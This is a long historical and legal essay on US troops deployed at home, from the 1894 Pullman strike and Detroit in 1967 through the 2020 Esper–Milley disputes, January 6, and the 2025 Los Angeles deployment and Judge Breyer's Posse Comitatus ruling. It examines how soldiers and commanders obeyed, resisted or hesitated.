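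Between 1877 and 1945 presidents increasingly used the Army as a force "of first resort", according to Laurie and Cole, mostly in labour disputes and racial conflicts. In 1894 railway workers in much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars, in support of strikers at the company that made the cars. President Cleveland sent regulars into Chicago on 3 July to enforce a court injunction and keep the mail moving. Governor John Peter Altgeld protested that Illinois had not asked for help and did not need it. Cleveland did not issue a proclamation ordering the crowds to disperse until 8 July.

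The worst rioting in Chicago came after the regulars arrived. A federal commission later counted 12 people shot dead or fatally wounded. The Illinois militia killed at least four people when it fired into a crowd on 7 July, and the next day regulars killed a man in Hammond, Indiana. The Army caused few of the deaths, but its presence helped the railways defeat the strike.

In the summer of 1932, thousands of unemployed veterans of the First World War camped in Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. On 28 July, police shot and killed two veterans while trying to evict some of them. The commissioners who ran the District asked for troops, and President Hoover agreed without invoking the Insurrection Act. General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff, drove the veterans out with cavalry, tanks, bayonets and tear gas. His soldiers fired no shots, but they injured many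 people. Hoover had sent word not to cross the river to the main camp, but MacArthur crossed it and the camp burned down. Historians dispute whether the message reached him. If it did, MacArthur disobeyed the president by using more force than Hoover wanted.

### Troops sent to protect rights

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. A judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the Guard. A mob then surrounded the school. President Eisenhower invoked the provisions that are now sections 252 and 253, sent about 1,000 paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division, and federalised the Arkansas Guard. The paratroopers escorted the students to class. They hurt a few people, including a man a soldier hit with a rifle butt, but killed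 nobody.

Arkansas Guard members had blocked the students on Governor Faubus's orders, but within weeks members of the same force were protecting them on the president's orders. Guard members did not refuse either order en masse, though a judge had put an end to the first and many of the men probably disagreed with the second. Their obedience allowed Faubus to keep the students out and later helped end his obstruction.

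President Kennedy faced a similar problem at the University of Mississippi in 1962, when Governor Ross Barnett tried to stop James Meredith from enrolling as its first Black student. A mob attacked the federal marshals guarding the campus, and two people died in the riot. Federalised Mississippi Guard members were among the first soldiers to help the marshals. In 1965 President Johnson federalised the Alabama Guard to protect civil rights marchers on the road from Selma to Montgomery, after Governor George Wallace declined to protect them.

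### Detroit, 1967

Detroit is the best place to compare the Guard with the regular Army, because both served there in the same week under the same general. Rioting began on Sunday 23 July, and Michigan's governor, George Romney, sent in the Guard that evening. Late on Monday, President Johnson invoked what is now section 251 at Romney's request, federalised the Guard and ordered in paratroopers. Lieutenant General John Throckmorton took command of both forces and assigned the regulars to the east side of the city and the Guard to the west.

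Scheips (2005), in *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1945–1992*, the Army's official history of the period, gives these figures:

| | Michigan National Guard | Regular Army |
|---|---|---|
| Most troops deployed in the city | 7,269 | 3,589 |
| Rounds fired by 30 July | 156,391 | 206 |
| Deaths caused | 7, very likely 9 | 1 |

The Guard therefore fired about 21 rounds for each soldier deployed at the peak, and the regulars fired one round for every 17 soldiers. The estimates of deaths come from the presidential commission on the riots, which attributed 20 or 21 of the 43 deaths to the police. The University of Michigan's *Remembering the Casualties* attributes eleven deaths to the Guard. It also reports that the county prosecutor cleared police and troops in every killing it examined except those of three Black teenagers at the Algiers Motel.

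The comparison is not entirely fair to the Guard. Its soldiers had been on the streets for more than a day before the regulars arrived, and from Tuesday night most of the shooting was on the west side. Throckmorton later doubted the Guard's ammunition figure, and some of the missing rounds may have been lost rather than fired. He also admitted at the time that regulars would probably have had similar difficulties on the west side. Still, one regular battalion worked in the most active part of the eastern sector without firing a shot, and differences in timing and location are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

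Much of the Guard's shooting was a response to its own gunfire. A guardsman would shoot out a street light, others would report a sniper, and more guardsmen would open fire. On Tuesday night a machine gunner on a Guard tank fired at a flash in an apartment window, where someone had just lit a cigarette. The shots killed a four-year-old girl and nearly severed her aunt's arm. When paratroopers reached a school on the east side, they found guardsmen crouching in the dark, convinced that snipers had them pinned down. The paratroopers' colonel turned on the lights and told his men to stand where people could see them.

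Throckmorton's first order to the Guard was to unload all weapons and pocket the ammunition. Guardsmen were to load and fire only on an officer's command, and to stop shooting looters. Major General Schnipke, who headed Michigan's Guard, later said that its leaders "disagreed with the policy entirely". Many soldiers ignored the order or never received it. On Thursday and Friday an Army general questioned about 500 guardsmen at their posts and found that 90% still had loaded weapons. Early on Friday the Guard's division commander finally put the rule in writing, and by Throckmorton's account the shooting nearly stopped, though this was partly because the riot was already ending.

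The regulars had other advantages. More than a third were Vietnam veterans, and about a fifth were Black, while the Guard was almost entirely white. Guard members had little riot training and received vague instructions. Of 295 surveyed, 38% called their orders poor and confusing, and 46% said they had fired a weapon.

Throckmorton's rule had critics in Congress, including Representative Porter Hardy, who thought it preposterous to send soldiers to face snipers without letting them defend themselves. The casualties don't support his objection. The regulars suffered three injuries, none from gunfire. The one Guard soldier who died was caught in crossfire when his comrades opened fire on a car at a roadblock.

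The regulars were disciplined, but they still fatally shot one person, 19-year-old Ernest Roquemore. A paratrooper on a police raid fired at a man he believed had a pistol, and Roquemore ran into the line of fire. Throckmorton investigated and called the shooting justified, but Roquemore's father rejected the official account.

### Kent State, 1970

After Detroit, the Army pressed for better riot training in the Guard, but governors using their own troops did not have to follow its advice. In May 1970, Governor James Rhodes of Ohio sent the Guard to Kent State University at the mayor's request during protests over the invasion of Cambodia. The soldiers were under state, not federal, command.

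On 4 May 1970, Ohio National Guard soldiers at Kent State University used tear gas to break up a rally and then marched across the campus with loaded rifles. Some students threw stones. As the soldiers withdrew up a hill, 28 of them turned and fired more than 60 shots in 13 seconds, killing four students and wounding nine. Two of the dead had not been taking part in the protest, and the nearest of the four was about 80 metres from the soldiers.

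The guardsmen said they had feared for their lives. A presidential commission concluded that the shooting was unnecessary and inexcusable, and it urged the Guard to stop routinely issuing loaded rifles for student protests. Federal prosecutors charged eight guardsmen, but a judge acquitted them in 1974 because the evidence did not show that they had intended to violate the students' rights.

No one has established that an officer ordered the soldiers to fire. The duty to refuse an unlawful order does not help if frightened soldiers fire without one. If their rifles had been unloaded, each soldier would have had a few seconds to think while loading, and an officer would have had time to shout at them to stop.

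### Los Angeles, 1992

Riots broke out in Los Angeles on 29 April 1992, after a jury acquitted four police officers accused of beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Governor Pete Wilson called out the National Guard that night. Early on 1 May he asked for federal troops as well, because he thought the Guard was deploying too slowly. President George H. W. Bush invoked the Insurrection Act and federalised the Guard. *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* (Schnaubelt, 1997) reports that more than 10,000 Guard members, 2,000 Army soldiers and 1,500 Marines were in the area at the peak. It puts the death toll at 54 or more, and the California Military Museum puts it at 58.

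On 3 May some Marines went with police officers to a domestic dispute in Compton. Someone inside the house fired two rounds of birdshot through the door and hit the officers. One officer shouted "cover me!", which to police means pointing a weapon at the danger and being ready to shoot, but to Marines means firing to keep the enemy's head down while a comrade moves. The Marines fired more than 200 bullets into the house, which had children inside, but hit nobody.

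The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported only that the Marines had returned fire. Schnaubelt's account is more troubling because in it the Marines did exactly what they were trained to do. The Guard in Detroit had poor fire discipline, but the Marines in Compton were well disciplined and still almost killed a family. Training restrains soldiers in a city only if it prepares them for police work.

Few of the Guard soldiers had practised riot duty in the previous year. They learned crowd control in their armouries while they waited for equipment, but hardly used the training because they faced scattered looting instead of massed crowds. Their ammunition was about 250 miles away, and many units lacked the plates that stop a rifle from firing automatically. Partly for these reasons, the first troops took about 17 hours to reach the streets. Major General James Delk, who commanded Guard troops there,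 told Time that each soldier on patrol carried 30 rounds. He recalled that residents did not want the soldiers to leave.

Troops did little of the killing in Los Angeles, despite the shooting in Compton. The Los Angeles Times found that police and other law officers shot and killed ten men. But the regulars had an easier job than the police. According to the Marine Corps Association's *1992*, the worst was over by the time the Marines deployed on the streets on 2 May, and one of their company commanders thought their presence unnecessary.

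A legal mistake also limited what the troops did. The task force's commander believed that the Posse Comitatus Act still restricted his soldiers after the president had invoked the Insurrection Act, so he turned down many police requests that the Guard would have accepted when it was under the governor's command. His caution may have prevented some confrontations, but it frustrated the police.

### Presidents' reluctance

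Presidents have often hesitated before sending troops, for reasons that had little to do with principle. In Detroit, President Johnson made Governor Romney state clearly that he had lost control, and regulars arrived about 22 hours after Romney first sought help. Scheips thinks politics played a part, since Romney was a possible Republican candidate for president. The delay spared Johnson some blame, but it left the least experienced troops alone on the riot's worst day. Scheips considers such reluctance typical of presidents, which is hard to reconcile with Laurie and Cole's account of an Army "of first resort" in earlier decades.

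After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005, Governor Kathleen Blanco asked for federal troops but wanted to keep command of the state's National Guard. President George W. Bush's lawyers debated whether to invoke the Insurrection Act over her objection. His aides worried about how it would look for a Republican president to take control from a Democratic governor, and the Pentagon was wary of giving combat troops police work. Blanco rejected a compromise that would have put one general in charge of both forces. On 3 September, Bush sent about 7,000 active-duty troops for relief work, without police powers.

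By then people in New Orleans had waited days for food and rescue after Hurricane Katrina. The president could have sent regular troops with supplies earlier without invoking the Insurrection Act, because the Posse Comitatus Act has never prohibited relief work. But many of the reports of snipers and murders in the city were false or exaggerated, and soldiers sent in to fight an imagined insurgency might have repeated the Guard's mistakes in Detroit. Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who led the federal force, walked the streets telling soldiers to point their rifles at the ground.

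### How often soldiers refused

Documented refusals are few, and the clearest involve militia. In 1794 some men resisted the draft for Washington's march, and people in Maryland rioted against it. During the railway strike of 1877, many of Pittsburgh's militiamen sided with the strikers. Some stayed at home and others mingled with the crowd. This did not protect their neighbours, because the state brought in militia from Philadelphia who had no ties to the city. The Philadelphia militia opened fire and killed about 20 people.

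In August 1968, Black soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas held an overnight protest against being sent to Chicago for riot duty during the Democratic convention. Military police arrested 43 of them, and courts-martial followed. The Army still flew thousands of other soldiers to Chicago, where they stayed in reserve.

Some refusals have probably gone unrecorded, since a soldier can call in sick or aim high. But refusals may also have been rare because commanders seldom told regular troops to shoot people who posed no threat, so soldiers seldom had a manifestly unlawful order to refuse. In Detroit, the general ordered soldiers to unload their rifles to reduce the shooting, and some disobeyed by keeping them loaded.

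This history is weak evidence that soldiers would stop a president who wanted more force, because restraint came largely from presidents who hesitated and generals who controlled the ammunition. Either could have ordered the opposite. The commander of the Guard division in Detroit favoured shooting looters. If Johnson had put him in charge instead of Throckmorton, the paratroopers might have received different orders, and their conduct that week doesn't show whether they would have refused them.

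## What senior officers did in 2020 and January 2021

In June 2020, President Trump wanted active-duty soldiers in Washington, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to talk him out of it. In earlier crises, in Detroit in 1967 and New Orleans in 2005, the president had been the one who hesitated to send troops. On January 6, 2021, Pentagon leaders took more than three hours to send the National Guard to the Capitol, which was under attack.

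Investigators examined events on the streets much more closely than the private meetings in the Oval Office. Most of what the public knows about those meetings comes from people who attended them, some of whom had fallen out with Trump by the time they spoke about them.

### 1 June: the argument over troops

After Minneapolis police killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests spread across the country. Near the White House they were mostly peaceful by day and often violent at night. Forty-nine U.S. Park Police officers were injured in three days, according to the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Review of U.S. Park Police Actions at Lafayette Park* (2021).

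On the morning of 1 June, Trump met Esper, Milley and Attorney General William Barr. In his memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022), Esper wrote that Trump demanded 10,000 active-duty troops in the capital and asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs. Trump called the claim about shooting a lie. Barr said on television a few days after the meeting that Trump had not demanded 10,000 troops. But he and Esper agreed that Trump was advised to rely on the police and the Guard and keep regular troops as a last resort.

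This advice was private, and nobody in the room had received a formal order to refuse. Trump had not issued a proclamation under the Insurrection Act, and Esper later described the remark about shooting as a suggestion and a question.

Esper offered the National Guard as a substitute for active-duty troops. Eleven states sent about 3,900 Guard members to Washington, though several governors declined. The Pentagon also moved about 1,600 active-duty soldiers to bases near the city, including an infantry battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division. By Esper's account, the move was partly meant to satisfy Trump without putting the soldiers on the streets. It was also risky, because it put the paratroopers a short drive from the protests if Trump changed his mind. Esper decided on 3 June to send some of the soldiers home, then reversed himself after a meeting at the White House. The soldiers left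 within days without entering the city.

### Lafayette Square

Between 6:23 and 6:50 that evening, the Park Police and other agencies drove protesters out of the area around Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. At 7:01 Trump walked through the park to St. John's Church, where photographers took pictures of him holding a Bible. Esper and Milley walked with him, but Milley, who was in field uniform, left before the photographs.

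The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General found that the police had cleared the park so that a contractor could put up a fence, not for the photographs, as many people had concluded. The Park Police had begun planning the operation hours before they learned that Trump might come out. This is good evidence of the Park Police's reasons, but the investigators did not seek to interview Barr or White House staff about their own decisions, so it doesn't rule out pressure from either over the timing. The House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Bible Beating* (2023) called the operation "unjustifiably violent and unjustifiably sudden". Adam DeMarco, a Guard major who was there as a liaison officer, had also told Congress that the force was excessive.

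Soldiers played a limited part. The D.C. Guard helped hold the perimeter, and Esper said its members fired no tear gas or rubber bullets. The interior secretary had asked for Guard members to have special police powers on federal park land.

Esper said he had not known about the plan to clear the park and would not have expected to, since it was a police operation. His explanation of the walk changed. The Hill reported him saying on 2 June that he had thought he was going to talk to troops and look at a vandalised toilet block. The next day he said he had known they were going to the church, but not that it was for photographs. Neither he nor Milley resisted anything that evening, and their presence made the military appear to be taking part in the president's political event.

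### The helicopters

Later that night, a D.C. Guard medical helicopter hovered so low over protesters that the wind from its rotors sent them running. Esper ordered an inquiry soon after learning that the helicopter belonged to the Guard.

The Army's first investigation concluded that using medical helicopters had broken regulations, but Pentagon reviewers found no evidence for this, according to Army Times' *Guard helos over DC protest reasonable but confused by president's orders* (2021). The reviewers thought Trump's broad guidance to "flood the zone" with military support justified the flights, but found that the pilots had no specific training or procedures for civil disturbances. Military.com's *Army General Who Allowed Helicopter to Fly Low over DC Protesters* (2021) reported that the Guard general who allowed the low flight over protesters had acted within orders that went all the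 way up to the president, but had given unclear directions. Some of the soldiers involved faced discipline, according to Good Morning America's *Soldiers disciplined for helicopters hovering over BLM protesters in DC*.

In this case the Guard did receive and obey an order of sorts. While Esper and Milley were arguing against deploying paratroopers, a vague presidential instruction was passing down the chain of command to crews who had never trained for the job. A pilot told to "flood the zone" has no clear order to refuse and has to guess how much force his superiors want.

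### Dissent in public

On 2 June, Esper issued a message to the armed forces and Milley issued a memo about the oath to the Constitution. Esper later said that most of the service chiefs had wanted him to speak first. Hundman and Parkinson observed in *When Do They Shoot* that by 4 June the head of the National Guard and the Army secretary had made statements much like Milley's. Milley's memo was a mild form of public dissent because its timing implied that the president might ask soldiers to break their oath.

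At a press conference on 3 June 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that active-duty troops should police Americans only as a last resort and that "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act." He also regretted the phrase "dominate the battle space", which he had used two days earlier when urging governors to act, according to Rev's *Secretary of Defense Mark Esper Press Conference Transcript* (2020). Trump confronted him in the Oval Office on the day of the press conference, Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* reported. According to Esper's memoir, Trump shouted that Esper had taken away his authority to use the Act.

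Trump still had the legal power to issue the proclamation that afternoon and to dismiss Esper if he wouldn't carry out the order that followed. But Esper had made this far harder politically, because the public now knew that the defense secretary saw no need for troops. Esper, a political appointee, was dissenting openly before any order had been given. Such dissent is easier to defend from a cabinet member than from a general, because a cabinet member is a political figure whom the president chose and can remove.

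Milley apologised on 11 June in a recorded speech to graduates of the National Defense University. "I should not have been there," he said of the walk. He said his presence had created the impression that the military was involved in domestic politics.

Three days earlier, Milley had drafted a letter of resignation, which Susan Glasser and Peter Baker published in The New Yorker in 2022. In it he accused Trump of using the military to create fear and of doing lasting harm to the country. According to Glasser and Baker, he consulted former officials, including the former defense secretary Robert Gates, who urged him to stay, and he told his staff that he would fight from inside. He never sent the letter, so Trump went on taking advice from his chairman without knowing how far Milley had turned against him.

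### After the election

Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November 2020, six days after the election, and made Christopher Miller acting secretary. In December some of Trump's supporters publicly urged him to declare martial law. The Army secretary, Ryan McCarthy, and the Army's top general, James McConville, responded that the military had no role in deciding an American election.

Someone in Trump's circle also drafted an executive order, dated 16 December, that would have directed the defense secretary to seize voting machines. White House lawyers opposed the idea and Trump never signed the draft, so neither Miller nor any officer below him had to decide whether to obey it.

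### The Guard on 6 January

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's victory. Some members of the D.C. Guard were on duty that day, mostly directing traffic. The Guard's commander, Major General William Walker, could not send them to the Capitol on his own authority. Memos that Miller and McCarthy had signed on 4 and 5 January restricted the Guard's equipment and the use of its reserve force.

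The head of the Capitol Police called Walker for help at 1:49 p.m. Miller approved a full mobilisation of the D.C. Guard at about 3:04. McCarthy then went to police headquarters to work out a plan, and Miller did not approve the move to the Capitol until 4:32. Walker says nobody told him of that approval until 5:08, three hours and 19 minutes after the first call.

Lieutenant General Walter Piatt told Congress that McCarthy had notified Walker at 4:35, and the Pentagon inspector general's report adopted that timeline, citing an unnamed Army official, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). That is 33 minutes earlier than the time Walker gave. The Republican-led House Select Subcommittee on January 6 (2026) has since pointed to McCarthy's testimony that one of his staff, not he, made the calls. It also found no evidence that the plan McCarthy went to draft was ever written down. These findings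 make the official timeline doubtful, though they don't prove Walker's.

The reason for the delay is also disputed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021) concluded that Pentagon officials had neither delayed nor obstructed the response. The Democratic-led House committee that first investigated the attack blamed confusion among Pentagon leaders and found no deliberate delay. Republicans on the Committee on House Administration accused senior officials of holding the Guard back because they worried about "optics". Walker had testified that Army generals raised the same worry on a conference call while rioters were inside the Capitol, but generals on the call disputed his account.

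It is also unclear whether Trump had ordered anything. A few days earlier he had told Miller to have enough soldiers ready to keep the event safe, according to the Office of Rep. Loudermilk's *Rep. Loudermilk Highlights DoD IG Report Flaws*. Miller told investigators he took this as "banter", and testified that he never received an order to have troops ready. If Trump's words were an order, Miller failed to carry it out. But Trump issued no written directive, and he did not call Miller on the day to ask for the Guard.

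Miller told the inspector general that he had not wanted soldiers at the Capitol while Congress was counting votes, because people were already talking about martial law and a coup. Criticism of the June deployment, including its use of helicopters, had also made Pentagon leaders wary. Caution had helped keep paratroopers away from protesters in June, but in January it probably contributed to leaving the police outnumbered for hours. Intended or not, the delay in answering a lawful request was the clearest harm caused by military reluctance in the whole period.

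### The calls to China and the chiefs' letter

Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021. He told senators under oath that intelligence had shown the Chinese feared an American attack, and that his task was to assure them none was coming. Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021) records him as saying that Esper directed the first call, that eight people sat in on it and that 11 sat in on the second. He said he told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the January call soon afterwards.

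In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described the calls as secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn Li if he were ordered to attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military*. "Secret" is a poor description, given how many people were listening. The claim about the promise is harder to dismiss, because although Milley denied that he would tip off an enemy, he acknowledged to House members that he had told Li that tensions would build before any war and that he would call. Miller said that he had never authorised such a call. Milley had claimed to have coordinated it with Miller's staff and briefed Miller afterwards, so both men may be telling the truth.

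No order to attack China existed, so Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart were not a refusal. Reassuring a rival is ordinary military diplomacy if civilians approve it. A real promise to warn China before an attack would have seriously breached civilian control, because it would have committed Milley to undermining an order that a president might lawfully give.

Also on 8 January, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask about the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. Afterwards he met key members of his staff to review the launch procedures. *Peril* reports that he told officers not to act on a launch order without involving him. Milley testified that he was not trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command, and that rules already required him to help inform the president before a launch. An instruction to consult him fits those rules, but an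 instruction to wait for his consent would have given him a veto that the law does not allow him.

In a signed letter to the armed forces on 12 January, all eight members of the Joint Chiefs condemned the attack on the Capitol, reminded troops to obey lawful orders and stated that Biden would become commander-in-chief on 20 January. Trump still disputed the result, but Congress had certified it five days earlier, so the chiefs were stating a legal fact, and no order contradicted it. It was still extraordinary that they felt they had to state it while Trump was their commander.

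### Whether Milley and the others overstepped

Those who think Esper and Milley protected the country emphasize that a president talked about shooting protesters and that his advisers kept paratroopers out of the capital without breaking the law. Hundman and Parkinson, who study disobedience by officers, argue that professional discipline can lead officers to resist, and suggest that this may explain the statements of early June. On this view, defense leaders used the memo, the apology and the January letter to tell soldiers whom they served at a time when soldiers might have doubted it.

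Critics say unelected officers were managing the president. Milley stayed in office intending to fight Trump, let him believe otherwise, and spoke to soldiers and a foreign general in ways Trump would probably have forbidden. Feaver would call some of this shirking. An officer with worse judgment could also do the same under a better president.

The first reading fits June 2020 better. Esper and Barr were civilians, their advice was proper, and Trump could still overrule it. The critics have a stronger case about Milley's later conduct, especially what he said to Li, though the most damaging account comes from a book with mostly anonymous sources. His defence relies largely on his own sworn testimony. Neither the investigations nor the memoirs identify a formal order that Milley or Esper refused.

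### Why active-duty troops stayed out of Washington

Trump never ordered active-duty troops in against the 2020 protests. Esper, Milley and Barr all opposed it, the National Guard gave him enough soldiers to look forceful, and the protests grew calmer within days. The law probably would not have stopped him quickly, because the Insurrection Act is broad and he commanded the District's Guard.

The outcome depended heavily on who held office. If the defense secretary had favoured a deployment, he could have sent the same 1,600 soldiers, and Milley could only have advised against it. Trump removed Esper within months, and in 2025 a different secretary sent Marines to Los Angeles. The paratroopers outside Washington, like those in Detroit, never received an order that tested them. Hundman and Parkinson quote a D.C. Guard soldier who thought that he and his comrades should not be "put against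 our own people" but had deployed anyway.

Police cleared people out of Lafayette Park even though the paratroopers were kept out of the city. Civilian federal agencies helped, including the Bureau of Prisons, whose officers answered to Barr. Hundman and Parkinson suggest that the administration may have turned to such forces partly because the military was reluctant.

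## How troops and commanders acted in the deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper helped talk President Trump out of putting active-duty soldiers on the streets of Washington. In June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up 2,000 California Guard members on the night Trump asked for them, and the first arrived in Los Angeles the next day. By the end of the year, Guard members had gone to five more cities or were waiting for a court to allow the deployment.

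| City | Dates | Troops and legal status | Stated purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | June to December 2025 | About 4,000 California Guard (Title 10) and 700 Marines | Protect federal staff and property during immigration protests | A judge found violations of the Posse Comitatus Act; an appeals court later held the call-up unlawful |
| Washington | From August 2025 | About 3,100 Guard in November 2026: the District's own under the president, other states' under Title 32 | Reduce crime | Continuing; appeal undecided |
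| Memphis | From autumn 2025 | Tennessee Guard (Title 32) | Support a crime task force | Legal challenge failed for lack of standing |
| Portland | Autumn 2025 | 200 Oregon Guard (Title 10) | Protect an immigration building | A judge barred the deployment |
| Chicago | October to December 2025 | Hundreds of Illinois and Texas Guard (Title 10) | Protect federal staff and property | Courts blocked the deployment |
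| New Orleans | December 2025 to August 2026 | Up to 350 Louisiana Guard, sent by the governor | Public safety | Ended after eight months |

Some of these soldiers had little to do. The Louisiana troops patrolled the French Quarter (Slayton, 2026, *National Guard ends eight-month deployment to New Orleans*). In November 2025, the appeals court let the president keep command of the Guard members in Oregon but left in place the ban on deploying them, according to an order by its chief judge, Murguia (2026). Murguia dismissed the government's appeals in February 2026 at the government's request. By the time of one appeal hearing, the Pentagon had sent about 200 of the California soldiers on to Portland and Chicago and left only about 85 in Los Angeles, Courthouse News reported.

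Far more is known about the Los Angeles deployment, because California took the government to trial. Over three days in August 2025, officers and officials testified before District Judge Charles Breyer about what they had told the troops to do.

### Orders and training in Los Angeles

The soldiers and Marines served in Task Force 51, under Major General Scott Sherman. On 7 June, the day of the call-up, leaders at the Army headquarters in charge of the task force held a briefing. William Harrington, a deputy chief of staff who had taught a course on military help to civilian authorities, said that Guard members would lose the power to enforce the law once the president federalised them, because the Posse Comitatus Act would then apply. According to Breyer (2025), *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief*, everyone in the room agreed, and the commanding general assured Harrington that the troops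 would not do police work.

The task force's training slides listed twelve functions that the Act forbids. But trainers told the troops orally that a "constitutional exception" allowed four of them: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. The exception supposedly covered anything done to protect federal property, staff or functions. According to the testimony, this instruction came "all the way from the top" of the department, and at first nobody put it in writing. On 23 June, about two weeks after the first soldiers arrived, Hegseth set out the theory in a memo that authorised troops to control crowds, detain people temporarily and carry out brief searches while protecting federal agents at work.

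Federal agencies had to submit a request each time they wanted soldiers. On 10 June someone from the Army headquarters emailed the agencies, advising them to write "protection" instead of "security" and saying that the military could not do a task they could not describe as protection. Breyer read the email as an attempt to get around the Act. More charitably, an officer may have been trying to keep requests within what the lawyers had approved. But the department never explained to the agencies what "protection" meant, so an agency could reword a request without changing the task.

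### From federal buildings to farms

The Marines only guarded federal property. On 12 June one of them stopped a veteran who had twice tried to enter a federal building without identifying himself, tied his hands and held him for about 25 minutes until federal officers took over. Breyer considered the incident too isolated to violate the Posse Comitatus Act.

Guard members had a wider role. Until mid-July they accompanied immigration officers on about three-quarters of immigration operations in and around Los Angeles, and they carried live ammunition. In Long Beach they blocked a main road in both directions while agents went to a house to look for a man who had thrown rocks during a protest.

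On 18 June more than 300 troops drove to a marijuana farm in Mecca, over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, and formed a perimeter with riot shields and military vehicles. They outnumbered the federal agents they were supporting by about 100, and there was no specific threat. On 10 July about 100 troops went to a marijuana farm in Carpinteria, where they helped close a road so that federal agents could finish faster. A video shows soldiers turning away a woman with a megaphone.

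On the same day, a crowd at a farm in Camarillo threw rocks at federal vehicles and damaged them with a makeshift spike strip. The agency in charge had cancelled its request for soldiers two days earlier but now asked for them again. About 80 came and helped seal off the roads. Of the farm operations, this one best fits the idea of protecting agents from violence.

### General Sherman's objection

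The Department of Homeland Security also wanted soldiers for an operation at MacArthur Park, in a part of Los Angeles with many immigrants. Agents would march across the park as a show of presence. The first plan scheduled the march for Father's Day and put military vehicles on the boulevard that runs through the park. Sherman objected that the park would be full of people, that the soldiers would be inside the area where agents were enforcing the law, and that the planned helicopters would draw hostile crowds.

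Gregory Bovino, the Homeland Security official leading the operation, responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. Breyer mentioned this because such an accusation could affect the decisions of officers responsible for upholding the Posse Comitatus Act.

The operation went ahead on the third attempt, on Monday 7 July, with Hegseth's personal approval. About 80 soldiers stayed outside the park in their vehicles and manned two traffic control points. Nobody resisted, and the soldiers did not have to protect anyone. The planners had rated the risk of cancelling the operation as low, and their only concern was that the public might think less of the federal government's ability to respond.

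Sherman had therefore used practical arguments to win a safer date and position for his troops. WTTW News' *Donald Trump’s Use of the National Guard During Los Angeles Immigration Protests* (2025) reported his testimony that he had also warned that the deployment might violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The deployment continued, and he kept commanding it. When an order's legality is disputed, civilian control requires officers to give their advice and then obey, as Sherman did.

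The task force had trained its rank-and-file soldiers to report violations of the rules on force, including breaches of the Act. The lack of known reports is weak evidence of what the soldiers thought, because they were taught in the same training that blocking a road for federal agents was allowed. Any soldier who noticed that this conflicted with the list of forbidden functions had already heard the official explanation.

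### Breyer's ruling

On 2 September 2025 Breyer ruled that the government had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. He found that the troops had exercised compulsory power over the public by setting up blockades and perimeters, and that their involvement had pervaded the civilian agents' work in operations where they matched or outnumbered the agents.

Breyer rejected the constitutional exception because the Act allows exceptions only where the Constitution or Congress "expressly" authorises them. He also thought the theory had no limit. Workplace inspectors and tax agents sometimes face danger too, so a president could send soldiers with almost any federal employee. At trial the government had even argued that it could deploy the troops preventively, without any actual threat. Breyer added that the exception, even if it existed, would not cover a show of presence in a park or the trips to Mecca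 and Carpinteria. He found nothing unlawful in how troops had guarded federal buildings.

The Act covers only willful violations. Breyer held that officials had acted willfully because they contradicted their own training slides and coached the agencies, and that a sincere belief in the exception was no excuse. But this was a civil suit against the government, and a prosecutor would find it much harder to convict a Guard member who had blocked a road after the Defense Department told him it was legal. Mirasola, a law professor, credited the opinion with uncovering important facts but thought it left critical legal questions unanswered (Mirasola (2025), in *The Lingering Uncertainty in Judge Breyer’s Newsom v. Trump Ruling*).

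Breyer barred the government from using troops in California for arrests, searches, patrols, traffic control, crowd control and similar work unless a valid exception applied. He delayed the order until 12 September, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump’s military deployment in Los Angeles violated 1878*, and the appeals court then kept it on hold. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) postponed the appeal until it had resolved the related cases about the call-up. In October 2026 it ruled that the president had no authority to take the California Guard. That ruling concerned the call-up, whereas Breyer had tried whether the troops' conduct violated the Posse Comitatus Act, which can happen even after a lawful call-up.

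### How violent Los Angeles was

The administration's case begins with the violence of 6 and 7 June. On 6 June, protesters outside a downtown federal complex threw concrete and bottles at officers and tried to batter down a garage gate with large rubbish containers. The next day, people in Paramount and Compton threw rocks, fireworks and a Molotov cocktail, burned a vehicle and briefly trapped an immigration agent in a car. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants appellants reply in support of motion to dismiss* (2026) described widespread violent protests aimed at impeding federal law enforcement. It also emphasised that the force shrank quickly. All the Marines had left within two months, and by December only about 100 Guard members remained.

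Testimony at the trial supported part of this argument. The soldiers' presence discouraged people from interfering with arrests, as the government intended. SFist's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Trump Must Return Control of National Guard* (2025) also quotes dissenting justices in the Chicago case, who wrote that protecting federal officers from "potentially lethal attacks" should not be thwarted.

Critics answered that the police had controlled the protests. On the first night the Los Angeles police pushed the crowd back, and most protesters had gone home by eleven. The sheriff sent 200 deputies to Paramount and Compton the next day. Over the two days, Breyer counted one recorded injury to an officer, a hurt wrist, and minor damage to two federal buildings. He compared the protests to the street parties after local teams win championships, which the same police forces handle without soldiers.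 Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) denied that there was "rampant lawlessness" in California and accused Trump of building a personal police force.

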